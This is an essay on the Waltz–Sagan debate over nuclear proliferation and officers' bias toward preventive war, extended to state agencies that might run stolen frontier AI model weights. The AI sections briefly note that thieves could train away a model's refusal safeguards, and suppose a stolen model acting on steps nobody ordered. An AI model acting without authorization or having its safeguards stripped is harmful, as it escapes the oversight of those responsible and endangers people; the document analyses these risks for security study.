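# Military Biases Toward Preventive War and the State Agencies That Might Run Stolen AI Models

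## What did Sagan argue, and against whom?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is a long-running argument in international relations over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries makes war more or less likely. Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of structural realism, the view that the distribution of power among states explains their behavior better than their internal makeup does. He expected a gradual spread to make war rarer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, expected more war, both deliberate and accidental, because the armed forces that handle the weapons do not reliably act in the state's interest. Waltz's position is called proliferation optimism, and Sagan's is called proliferation pessimism.

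Sagan was writing about nuclear weapons, but his argument may also apply to AI because it concerns the organizations that hold a dangerous new capability. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is a set of very large files. A foreign state that copied them could run the model on its own computers, and the work would probably fall to a military command, an intelligence service or a company close to the state. Nobody appears to have published a full analysis, along Sagan's lines, of whether such an agency would lean toward striking first, leave the model exposed, or lose control of it. Extending his argument to AI is therefore inference, and it is only as good as the resemblance between an agency with a stolen model and an army with a new weapon.

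### Waltz's case for optimism

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, began by noting that there had been no general war in the thirty-five years since 1945, whereas only twenty-one years had separated the first two world wars. He attributed this longer peace to two changes. Only two great powers remained, which made it easier for each to see where the danger lay, and both had nuclear weapons, which would make war between them frighteningly destructive.

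Waltz expected the destructiveness of nuclear war to restrain new nuclear states too. Governments start conventional wars on bad information, he argued, because defeat is distant and the damage limited, so a gamble on winning can look sensible. Britain and France, for example, blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans, expecting an easy victory. When the enemy has nuclear weapons, a government worries about whether it will survive rather than whether it will win. A leader who cannot tell whether the enemy would destroy two cities or ten still knows enough not to attack, so intelligence errors that would ruin a conventional campaign hardly matter.

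A small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. An attacker's expected loss is roughly the probability of retaliation times the damage it would do. When the damage is the attacker's largest cities, even a low probability makes the expected loss greater than anything the war could win. Waltz thought governments did not need to do this calculation to be deterred. To attack safely, a state would have to know beforehand that it could destroy every warhead its enemy could deliver. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest. A poor country can therefore deter with very little. Waltz imagined one that has ten real weapons and ten dummies and lets its neighbors infer a larger number.

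Borrowing from the political scientist Shai Feldman, Waltz required only that rulers be "sensitive to costs". He deliberately chose examples of rulers who seemed unlikely to meet that standard. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped provoking Britain when it seemed British troops might come, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya was open to mediation when his country and Egypt raided each other in 1977.

Waltz also anticipated the objection that officers might be readier than civilians to use nuclear weapons, and that civilians in some new nuclear states might be unable to stop them. He answered that soldiers may well be more cautious than civilians, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He offered no cases to support this, and it is one of the points Sagan challenged.

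### Sagan's reply

Sagan published "The Perils of Proliferation" in the journal *International Security* in 1994. A revised version, *More Will Be Worse*, is his chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, the book in which he and Waltz argue against each other, first published in 1995. They later added passages on terrorism and missile defense and a chapter on India and Pakistan, according to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of the revised edition.

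Sagan argues, most plainly in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (2001), that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, rather than "states" or "statesmen." He does not dispute that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, or that any sane leader can see it. His argument also does not rely on mad dictators, who had been the usual worry of people who doubted deterrence. Waltz infers what a country will do from what would be good for it. Sagan thinks this confuses advice to rational states with a prediction about real ones.

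He organizes the dispute around three things that have to go right if nuclear deterrence is to be stable:

- **No preventive war during the transition.** While one state has nuclear weapons and its rival is still building them, the armed state must hold off from attacking.
- **Survivable forces.** Each side needs weapons that could come through a first strike in good enough order to retaliate.
- **No accidental or unauthorized use.**

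Sagan presents these as requirements of Waltz's own framework, but Waltz's 1981 list was a little different. Waltz required that part of the force appear able to survive an attack, that its survival not depend on firing early at what might be a false alarm, and that nobody be able to set off the weapons by accident or without permission. He treated preventive war separately and thought it unpromising, because a state that struck early would have to strike again or occupy the country, and one that struck late would risk a nuclear reply. By putting preventive war first, Sagan draws attention to the period before mutual deterrence exists, when Waltz's reassurances are weakest.

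Sagan uses organization theory to explain why a state might fail at any of the three even though succeeding is plainly in its interest. Organization theory is the study of how routines, limited information and internal rivalry shape what large organizations do, and Sagan draws on two of its themes.

One is bounded rationality. People in large organizations mean to act sensibly, but they can calculate and coordinate only so much, so they simplify. They follow standard procedures instead of reasoning each case through. They take the first option that is good enough ("satisficing"). They look for information where their training and past experience have taught them to look, which leaves blind spots. And they focus on a narrow measure of success until it displaces the purpose behind it. Sagan uses the Soviet deployment in Cuba, which Waltz used for his example of the missing 10 percent, to show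 how a routine can undermine what leaders want. The Kremlin badly wanted the missiles hidden, but the construction crews laid out the sites in the patterns they used at home, and American photo analysts recognized them.

The other theme is conflict inside the organization. An army or a ministry consists of units that care about their own size, budget and autonomy, and its policy comes out of bargaining among them. Sagan quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow on civilian equivalents, such as quarrels between sales and production departments or between doctors and hospital administrators. In the armed forces, the crews who operate a weapon and their commanders have different interests, as do the individual services and the joint staff. In the early 1950s, US Navy leaders were cool toward submarine-launched missiles, in part because they feared for the budgets of traditional navy programs. Their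 reaction was rational, since they were protecting programs they valued, but it took civilian outsiders to get the missile program moving. The missiles later became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

These habits matter more if they consistently favor one choice. Sagan thinks they lead officers to favor preventive war, through professional training, a preference for offensive plans and a narrow view of what counts as victory.

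Most of Sagan's evidence is American. He defends this choice because more of the American record is open, and because the United States has a highly professional military under strong, long-established civilian control, so any problems found there should be worse in most other countries. I would accept that second reason more readily for accidents and for poorly protected forces, where professionalism and oversight should help but the record shows problems anyway.

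The United States is less clearly a hard case when it comes to preventive war. It had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s, so its officers could recommend an option that the armed forces of most new nuclear states will never have.

Sagan argues that civilian control keeps military biases from leading to disaster. Under civilian control, political leaders outside the military decide whether to use force and check military plans. He expects new nuclear states to have less of it. Many of the states he had in mind had military governments, or civilian governments so weak that officers had a direct say in policy. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty over competence and shape defense policy to protect the regime. Soldiers who spend their energy on domestic politics get worse at their profession, including looking after dangerous weapons.

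The prediction is conditional, though, and varies widely by country. Sagan contrasts India, where civilians long kept the military out of almost all nuclear policy, with Pakistan, where the military largely ran the program even under elected governments. Benazir Bhutto, then Pakistan's prime minister, said the military did not consult her before ordering the assembly of the country's first nuclear weapon in 1990.

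### Preventive and preemptive attack

People often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably because both describe striking first, but Waltz distinguished them. A state attacks preventively when no attack by its rival is imminent, but the rival is weaker and catching up, and the state would rather fight now than later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981 was preventive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike and hopes to weaken that attack, whichever of them is stronger.

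American policy made the same distinction in 1950. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper that *More Will Be Worse* discusses, ruled out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union except in response to an attack that was already under way or imminent.

The distinction matters because preventing preemption and preventing preventive war require different measures. A government can take away an enemy's reason to preempt by making its own forces hard to destroy, since a surprise attack then gains little. This doesn't prevent a preventive war during the transition, when the weaker side has no such forces yet and the stronger side worries about what its rival will have in a few years. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, also points out that an adversary might notice the preparations for a preventive war and preempt.

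### What a thief gains by copying a model's weights

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights, the code that uses them and enough computing hardware can run the model. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place.

RAND, an American research organization, stresses that the weights embody the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, so a thief gets the product of all that at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the weights of a frontier model confer "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and train it further for its own purposes without doing any research. Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that this training can remove the safeguards that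 make a model refuse harmful requests. He thinks the best target for a state is a model that its developer has not released. If the developer is using the model privately to speed up its own AI research, a thief could do the same.

The thief still lacks a good deal, most obviously computing hardware, which limits how many copies of the model an agency can run at once and how much computation each can use. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it has too few specialized chips to compete with the developer on price. An agency that wants the model for espionage or cyber operations would need far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers, so the shortage is less limiting than it may seem.

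Skilled staff are harder to do without. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the weights from what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that let a developer build the next model. Those insights are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Even running a stolen model could take work. One answer in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing* estimates that a thief with only the weights and no code would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design is. That range is a guess, and the case is unlikely because, according to the same discussion, a thief who could reach the weights could probably take much of the code as well.

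The developer keeps training after the theft, while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief can improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have roughly tripled effective computing power each year, while the computing power developers use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, that is roughly fifteenfold annual growth. At that pace, a copy stolen at the frontier would, a year later, be competing with models trained with more than ten times as much effective computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which studies AI companies short of computing power rather than thieves, finds that borrowing from the leaders mainly helps a company that is behind catch up. Catching up can make it easier to overtake the leaders later.

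The comparison with bombs is weaker here. Waltz liked the strategist Bernard Brodie's remark that weapons which do not have to fight their own kind do not become useless when better ones appear. An old warhead can still destroy a city. But a stolen model that an agency uses to break into networks does have to fight its own kind, since defenders may have newer models, and it becomes less useful as those models improve.

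Theft also removes two of Waltz's reasons for reassurance. He welcomed a slow spread of nuclear weapons but warned that a rapid one might be destabilizing, because states need time to learn to live with their weapons. He also thought that unstable governments would seldom manage to build a bomb, since that takes years of steady administration. Copying a model file doesn't, although an agency would still need some time and steady administration to make much use of it.

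### What the three requirements ask of a stolen model

Sagan's conclusions about nuclear states depend heavily on who controls the armed forces. Applying them to a stolen AI model therefore requires knowing which agency runs it, whom that agency answers to, and whether its staff share the outlook Sagan attributes to military officers. His evidence is about officers, but intelligence services and state-linked companies recruit, train and reward people differently.

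The requirement that nobody start a preventive war applies to both sides of a theft of model weights. With nuclear weapons, the state that already has them might attack the state still building them. After a theft, the country that lost the weights might want to strike the holder's data centers before the holder can build on what it took, and the holder might want to act while its copy is still close to the frontier. The question for each government is whether the agencies advising it would push it toward attacking, and whether anyone would overrule them.

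Survivability then depends on buildings, power supplies and people. An agency can copy a weights file and hide the copies in an afternoon, but it cannot do that with a data center or the engineers who keep the model running. Protecting them costs money that the agency could spend on more computing, so it might not pay for protection until it had been attacked.

The ban on accidental and unauthorized use has to cover more dangers with AI than it did with bombs, because an AI model can work through a long series of steps by itself, while a warhead does nothing until someone fires it. An officer might use the model without permission, or the model might do something nobody ordered. It is unclear whether an agency working in secret, with a system that other people designed, could catch either one in time.

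## Why would a military organization favor preventive war?

In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan concedes Waltz may be right that officers are no more inclined than civilians to recommend military interventions in general. But he expects officers to be more inclined to recommend preventive war, and he gives five reasons.

### Sagan's five reasons

Officers are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable. Sagan attributes this partly to who chooses a military career and partly to training. If war with a rival is inevitable, the best time to fight is before the rival has built up the means to retaliate.

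Such officers were common in Europe before 1914. *Militarism*, by the political scientist Van Evera (2001), quotes Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, who declared in 1913 that a European war had to come sooner or later. Moltke's uncle, who held the same post from 1857 to 1887, thought war with France inevitable as early as 1860, and in 1871 he forecast war with Russia, although relations with Russia were then good. War with France came ten years after his prediction, and war with Russia came after forty-three. Forecasts without dates are hard to refute, and they don't help anyone decide whether to fight in a given year.

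Prussian and German officers pressed Otto von Bismarck for preventive wars almost continually while he was in office. He refused to fight merely because a worse war might come later, and *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) quotes his reason: "I cannot look into Providence's cards".

Van Evera explains officers' expectation of war differently. A threatening world justifies a bigger military budget, and finding threats is part of an officer's job. Officers therefore exaggerate threats when talking to civilians, and with enough repetition they may come to believe their own exaggerations, an effect he calls "blowback". If he is right, the expectation of war depends less on what kind of person enlists than on the institution's circumstances. He expects the problem to be worse where officers live apart from civilian society and run their own affairs.

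Sagan's second reason is that training narrows what officers count as success. They learn to approach security problems with strict operational goals, so they define victory as defeating the enemy's forces. A civilian leader would also consider whether allies will object, whether voters will accept the attack and whether it is right. Sagan expects officers to give these concerns less weight.

Third, officers prefer offensive and decisive operations, such as preventive war. The attacker chooses when to fight, uses plans its staff has already worked out, and makes the enemy improvise. Concentrating force in one large blow may also keep casualties down and is more likely to produce a decisive military result than a stalemate.

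The last two reasons concern the war's aftermath. Armed forces plan incrementally, so a staff works on the war plan first and leaves the occupation for later. Officers also have narrow jobs and regard managing the postwar world as the politicians' responsibility. These reasons overlap, but a staff that planned further ahead and noticed the problem of occupation might still leave it to somebody else.

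Sagan says that most organizations plan incrementally and that most people in large organizations keep to their own jobs. Expecting war and preferring the offensive are more specific to soldiers. An organization could therefore neglect the aftermath of an attack without being particularly inclined to attack.

### Where the preference for the offensive comes from

Before the First World War, armies had good evidence that defenders were gaining the advantage. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) lists four wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War, that had shown the power of the new defensive weapons. European armies planned to attack anyway. The political scientists Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Van Evera looked for the reason in how an offensive benefits the organization that carries it out.

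One benefit of an offensive for the military is autonomy. A government that fights defensively usually expects to settle for a compromise, so politicians need a say in how the army fights. An offensive aims at victory, so generals can ask politicians not to interfere until the war is won.

Attacking also makes the army's own work more predictable, because the attacker follows its routines while the defender reacts. William Tecumseh Sherman, the Union general in the American Civil War, wanted the enemy to guess at his plans instead of having to guess at theirs. Predictability appeals strongly to soldiers because, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, most armies go for years without any reliable test of whether their methods work. Soldiers also know how quickly a modern force can collapse. In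 1967 Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a day, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers in a day at Midway. An officer who fears this for his own side has a reason to strike first even if his government is content with the status quo.

Finally, attacking is usually harder than defending, so a government that adopts an offensive strategy has to buy larger forces. Van Evera points out that officers therefore have to describe attacking as easy when the government is choosing a strategy and as hard when it is setting the budget.

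His best evidence that generals were biased, rather than honestly mistaken, is the gap between what they said in public and in private. Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up Germany's plan to attack Belgium and France, insisted on it in policy discussions but called it "an enterprise for which we are too weak" in his private papers. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better rifles help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage grows to 10,000. Foch's arithmetic is correct, but he left out that attackers under that much fire have to stop advancing and take cover.

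Snyder, in *Ideology of the Offensive*, studied the French, German and Russian war plans of the same period and concluded that planners' biases encouraged offensive postures even when the motive was self-defense. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compared organization theory with balance-of-power theory as explanations of British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. Civilians alarmed about foreign threats sometimes overrode the military's preference for offense in those years. Britain's Royal Air Force resisted civilian demands to move resources from bombers to the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain. According to Van Evera, the Air Staff tried to shut down the Spitfire and Hurricane production lines as late as May 1940.

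Elizabeth Kier, also a political scientist, denied that armies have any standing preference for the offensive. Her main counterexample was the French army between the wars, which planned to defend. Her explanation starts with domestic politics. The French left distrusted a professional army and wanted short-service conscripts, and in 1928 parliament cut service to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could fight only a methodical defensive battle, and built their doctrine around that belief. Officers with a different culture might have responded to the same law by planning to attack.

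Kier's objection is serious for anyone trying to predict doctrine from only the fact that an organization is an army. It weakens Sagan's argument less, because that argument requires only a tendency and his other four reasons do not depend on doctrine.

Preferring to attack is also different from wanting a war. An army can plan to take the offensive once war begins and still hope that it never does. Van Evera himself thinks armed forces have no innate preference for war, and he quotes a tsarist officer's complaint that war "spoils the armies". But a preference for the offensive makes a first strike look more likely to work, and with fewer losses.

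### How the biases combine

None of these writers puts the argument in symbols, but a simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows how the biases interact. Suppose a government should strike if

S + P < r · q · L

S is the military losses from striking, including those from any retaliation. P is the political and postwar burdens, such as lost allies, domestic opposition, and an occupation. On the right-hand side, q is the chance of a later war if nobody strikes now, L is the loss from that war, and r is the chance that the strike removes the danger. That side is the expected future loss that a strike would avoid.

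Let S = 25, P = 40, r = 1, q = 0.2 and L = 100. A leader who counts all the costs compares their total of 65 with an avoided loss of 20, and decides against preventive war. The table shows what happens when an adviser ignores P, puts the probability of war at 0.6, or does both.

| Adviser's view | Cost of striking | Loss avoided | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every cost, q = 0.2 | 65 | 20 | Refrain |
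| Ignores P, q = 0.2 | 25 | 20 | Refrain |
| Counts every cost, q = 0.6 | 65 | 60 | Refrain |
| Ignores P, q = 0.6 | 25 | 60 | Strike |

With these numbers, neither bias alone is enough to make an adviser favor a strike. That isn't always true, since an adviser who counted every cost but put the chance of war at 0.7 would favor one. But the example shows why Sagan's reasons are more dangerous together than they look individually. Selection, socialization and blowback raise q, while purely military logic, incremental planning and narrow jobs shrink P.

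Two advisers can agree about the enemy and still give opposite advice. One who counts P will favor a strike only if the chance of war is above 0.65, while one who ignores P will favor it above 0.25. If a general who ignores P and a foreign minister who counts it both put the chance at 0.4, the general will recommend striking and the minister will recommend waiting. Better intelligence about the rival's intentions will settle their disagreement only if it moves their shared estimate above 0.65 or below 0.25.

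The preference for offensive operations affects S and r. Waltz argued that a state would have to repeat its attack or occupy the country, which implies that r is low for a single strike and that S and P are high for anything more thorough. Generals have often been optimistic about how long the results of an attack would last. Van Evera cites Nathan Twining, a former US Air Force chief of staff, who wrote that an attack in the late 1940s could have eliminated Russian power "for generations to come". After the 1967 war, the Israeli general Ariel Sharon thought the Arab states were so weakened that he would be too old to fight in the next war, but he fought in two more.

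Once the rival has even a few nuclear weapons, S may rise sharply. Above 60, even the adviser in the last row of the table would refrain. Waltz relies on this when he says that a rudimentary arsenal ends any rational case for preventive war. Sagan responds that American officers kept arguing for preventive war for years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

### American officers and the Soviet bomb

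In a top-secret report on postwar policy in September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, called for readiness to strike first once "forces of aggression are being arrayed against us". Sagan counts this as advocacy of preventive war, although an enemy whose forces are already gathering may be about to attack, which would make the strike closer to preemption. Within months of the war's end, the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee made a less ambiguous recommendation. Silverstone recounts that it favored a nuclear strike if Soviet industrial and scientific progress suggested that the Soviet Union could eventually attack the United States, or even defend itself against an American attack.

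The United States could have done little at the time, since it had only 13 atomic weapons in July 1947. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that President Truman consider a war plan calling for about 100 bombs. The country had 50, and 32 aircraft to deliver them. Silverstone concludes that nobody can tell from these years whether moral objections would have held back a government that was able to act.

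By April 1950 the question was harder to avoid. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb the previous August, and NSC-68 estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 20 weapons and would have 200 by mid-1954. It gave three arguments against attacking first. First, American bombs would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. Second, many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Third, allies would too, especially in Western Europe, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterward. An officer could have made the first argument, which is about S and r, while the other two are about P.

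That September, Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that if someone gave him the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Truman fired him. Other officers then became more careful in public, but Sagan names six generals who privately sympathized with preventive war, and Air Force doctrine manuals continued to support it.

All six of those generals, like Anderson, belonged to the Air Force. Preventive war had advocates elsewhere, such as Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project. Still, the concentration in one service suggests another explanation, that officers favored the kind of war their own service would fight. Van Evera notes that in the 1950s the Air Force wanted a nuclear strategy that required large strategic forces, while the Army and Navy accepted a strategy that required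 far smaller forces. This is compatible with Sagan's theory, because he expects services to protect their own interests. But the concentration makes the American record weaker evidence about soldiers as a whole than the number of generals implies.

After China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's senior military advisers joined the civilians in recommending against using the atomic bomb in Korea, so officers were not simply keen to use it. Officers and civilians disagreed about whether to start a war with the Soviet Union before it grew stronger.

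The discussion returned to the highest levels when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. The Air War College produced a study called Project Control. It proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe, abandoned its alliance with China and dissolved the Cominform, the body through which it coordinated foreign communist parties. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received the study enthusiastically in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it was "simply another version of preventive war."

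Twining, then Air Force chief of staff, had gone furthest. In an August 1953 memorandum to the other chiefs, "The Coming National Crisis", he warned that Soviet nuclear forces would eventually be able to destroy the United States. If Washington had not achieved its aims by other means before then, he wrote, it would have to recognize a "time of decision". The armed forces had to be ready to support decisions that might involve general war. Sagan treats this as a recommendation to attack. The wording is a little more guarded, but Twining plainly thought the choice would get worse with time.

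The Joint Chiefs argued more calmly. In November 1954 Radford told the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, that he knew official policy prohibited preventive war. He added that if the United States kept merely reacting to communist moves, it could expect a showdown by 1959 or 1960. The chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came "prior to Soviet achievement of atomic plenty."

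Sagan finds that Eisenhower refused for practical rather than moral reasons. The president doubted that war was inevitable, because deterrence might hold and the Soviet system might eventually fall from within. He expected even a successful first strike to lead to a long conventional war. Above all, he could not see what would follow victory. In June 1954 he described to a group of officers a devastated region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications, and asked, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He also feared that the United States would come out of such a war with a dictatorial government. He estimated a lower q and a far higher P than his generals did.

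Eisenhower was a career soldier who had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe, and he had been through the same selection and training as the men he overruled. But his job had changed. As president, he had to answer for the occupation, the allies and the voters. One case is weak evidence, but this one fits the explanation based on officers' narrow responsibilities better than the one based on who joins the army.

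Some civilians also argued for preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson argued for it in private. Silverstone shows that Russell's argument rested on a belief that war between the great powers was inevitable. The anti-communist writer James Burnham thought a first strike could be "morally obligatory" if it saved lives in a war that was coming anyway. Evidently, civilians could also have high estimates of q. Sagan replies that officers were the main and most persistent advocates within the government.

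He claims that the military argument might have prevailed without Truman's and Eisenhower's wider objections, not that the United States came close to attacking. The documents show what officers recommended, but not how many would have given the order themselves. A general who knows that the president will refuse can recommend a war without having to answer for it.

### China, Pakistan and India

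China was the rising power in the early 1960s. State Department officials expected it to remain weak and cautious even with a nuclear bomb, and thought an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. The Joint Chiefs expected a Chinese bomb to have a marked effect on American security. They judged that conventional weapons could destroy the Chinese nuclear sites, but also recommended considering nuclear weapons.

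The civilians rejected the plan, but hardly on principle. Sagan reports that officials under both Kennedy and Johnson sounded out Moscow about joining, or at least tolerating, an American strike. When Moscow declined, the officials worried that it might retaliate for a strike. If Moscow had agreed, the civilians might have chosen preventive war.

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Soviet air units went on alert and practiced bombing runs against mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, did not approve the attack. Sagan attributes this partly to an American nuclear alert that raised the risk of strong opposition. In both episodes, fear of another nuclear power explains some of the restraint that he credits to civilian judgment.

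Pakistan is a test case for what happens when soldiers hold political power. In the fall of 1962, while the Indian army was fighting China, senior Pakistani officers urged President Ayub Khan to attack India. Ayub, a general who had taken power in a coup, refused. In September 1965 his government went to war, trying to conquer Kashmir before India could complete an expected military build-up. This is the only case in Sagan's record where the preference for fighting now rather than later led to a decision to go to war, and it happened under a military government, as he would predict. It was also a conventional war between two countries without nuclear weapons, so a mistake risked much less harm than anything Eisenhower had to consider. We would need a wider comparison to tell whether the pattern holds across many countries and in more recent strikes on nuclear programs.

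Indian officers pressed for preventive action despite firm civilian control. In the early 1980s senior commanders recommended bombing Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta, but Indira Gandhi's government refused. Sagan thinks the idea persisted. In late 1986 the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, began the Brasstacks exercise near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan mobilized in response, and the two countries came close to war.

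One of General Sundarji's senior associates said that Sundarji hoped the Brasstacks exercise would provoke a Pakistani move that would give India an excuse to attack and destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. Sagan prefers this account to the usual explanation, which is that Pakistan misread a clumsy exercise. P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's Western Army at the time, wrote in his memoirs that Brasstacks was a plan to create a war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about it. Two officers' recollections are not conclusive, but if they are right, civilian control has a weakness not seen in the American cases, because a general without the authority to start a preventive war may be able to create a crisis that leads civilian leaders to order one.

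Gandhi considered attacking in January 1987. Sundarji assured him that India could protect its cities from a Pakistani counterattack, possibly a nuclear one, but could not say how when the others at the meeting pressed him. An adviser from the Ministry of Defense argued that "India and Pakistan have already fought their last war", and that view prevailed. The two countries did fight again, at Kargil in 1999, but they kept that war to the mountains of Kashmir.

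## Do soldiers press for preventive war more than civilians do?

Sagan chose his own cases, and most of them are American, so they might not be typical. Other political scientists have compared thousands of leaders and governments, and Israel and the United States have debated or carried out several more preventive attacks. The evidence bears on three claims that are easy to run together:

- Officers are readier than civilians to use force in general.
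- Officers are readier to recommend preventive war in particular, which is what Sagan argued.
- States whose armed forces escape civilian control start more conflicts, whatever their officers privately think.

Any one of these could be true without the others. An officer might oppose most foreign interventions and still want to fight a rising rival. A junta might start wars because it fears being overthrown.

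Most of the statistical studies count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from moving troops to a border as a threat to launching an invasion. The data record who began each dispute but not why, so they can't distinguish a preventive attack from one meant to seize territory. The studies test the first and third claims fairly directly and Sagan's own claim only indirectly.

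### Are officers readier to use force in general?

The traditional answer is no. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book shaped the study of relations between soldiers and governments, wrote that "the military man rarely favors war". In his account, officers see threats everywhere and always want more weapons, but they regard war as a last resort because their own people will die in it and a defeat can end their careers.

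American evidence mostly supports Huntington. *Speak softly and carry a big stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver 2002) covers American disputes from 1816 to 1992. As the share of veterans in Congress and the executive branch rose, the United States became less likely to start a dispute, but once a dispute had begun, a government with more veterans used more force.

It is hard to isolate the effect of veterans in government by studying a single country, because their share changes slowly. According to The Nation, veterans fell from nearly three-quarters of Congress in the early 1970s to 17 percent in 2020, but much else about American foreign policy also changed in those years.

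Surveys avoid that problem by asking soldiers and civilians the same questions at the same time. The Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a research group in North Carolina, ran a large one in 1998–99, and Feaver and Gelpi based a book on it. Andrew Bacevich summarizes their findings in a review for the Independent Institute. Civilians who had never served were more willing than officers to use force, especially where no vital national interest was at stake. Veterans agreed with the officers. Once a war was under way, officers wanted fewer limits on how to fight it.

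In typical interventions of the 1990s, such as those in Haiti and Kosovo, the United States did not face an enemy that was growing stronger. Officers who dislike such missions might still want to attack a rival that is building a nuclear arsenal. The survey therefore supports Sagan's concession about ordinary interventions but does not test his main argument.

His argument depends more on how officers see the future. In *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Zwald and Berejikian (2022) asked 470 active-duty American officers and a representative sample of the public about the usefulness of force, the direction of national security over the next decade, and the causes and costs of future wars. They confirmed parts of Huntington's account but found important differences that do not fit it. The earlier Triangle survey found that people with military experience were more likely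 to see China as a threat.

Officers who are less eager to fight than civilians can still recommend preventive war if they are alarmed enough. Huntington thought officers judge other states by their capabilities rather than their intentions, and an officer who does that will find a rival's growing arsenal frightening however friendly its government is. This raises the officer's estimate of q, the chance of a later war, in the inequality used earlier to compare striking with waiting. A high enough q favors striking, even for someone who hates war.

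Evidence from other countries is less favorable to soldiers. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They suspected that earlier studies had disagreed because those studies treated all military service alike. Service might make leaders comfortable with force, but those who saw combat might also have learned how much harm it does. Horowitz and Stam counted leaders as combat veterans if they had deployed to a place where the enemy could kill them.

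In the raw data, leaders who had never served in the military started a dispute in about 14 percent of their years in office, compared with about 22 percent for combat veterans and 24 percent for leaders who had served without seeing combat. After Horowitz and Stam adjusted for the country's power, its political institutions, recent challenges from other states and the leader's age, the difference between combat veterans and civilians disappeared. Service without combat still raised the probability of starting a dispute by 55 percent, and having been a rebel raised it by 58 percent.

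The 55 percent figure may be a little high. The coefficient in their basic model implies the odds rose by about 46 percent, and a probability can't rise by a larger proportion than the odds do. For wars alone, service without combat roughly doubled the odds, but that estimate is less precise because wars are rare.

These averages combine very different results from different political systems. In strongly autocratic states, leaders who had served without combat were about 15 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who had never served, and combat veterans were about 8 points more likely. In all other states, both differences were close to zero. Horowitz and Stam suggest that brutal political systems promote people who are unusually willing to use violence.

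It is also unclear whether combat makes people cautious. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers in which those who had fought were less sensitive to risk, and a study in Burundi which found that people in villages exposed to fighting were more risk-seeking.

On average, veterans who govern democracies show no sign that military life gave them a lasting taste for force. A veteran head of state is an imperfect stand-in for a serving general, as Eisenhower's presidency shows, but this evidence still makes the claim that officers favor force in general look weak, at least where other people can restrain them.

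### Does military rule lead to more conflict?

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) was the first quantitative test of the belief that officers are more cautious than civilians in a crisis. It found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control.

This may be consistent with the American evidence. Sechser suggests that officers may look cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for a failed military action. If he is right, the restraint of American generals is weak evidence of how generals behave when they answer to no one.

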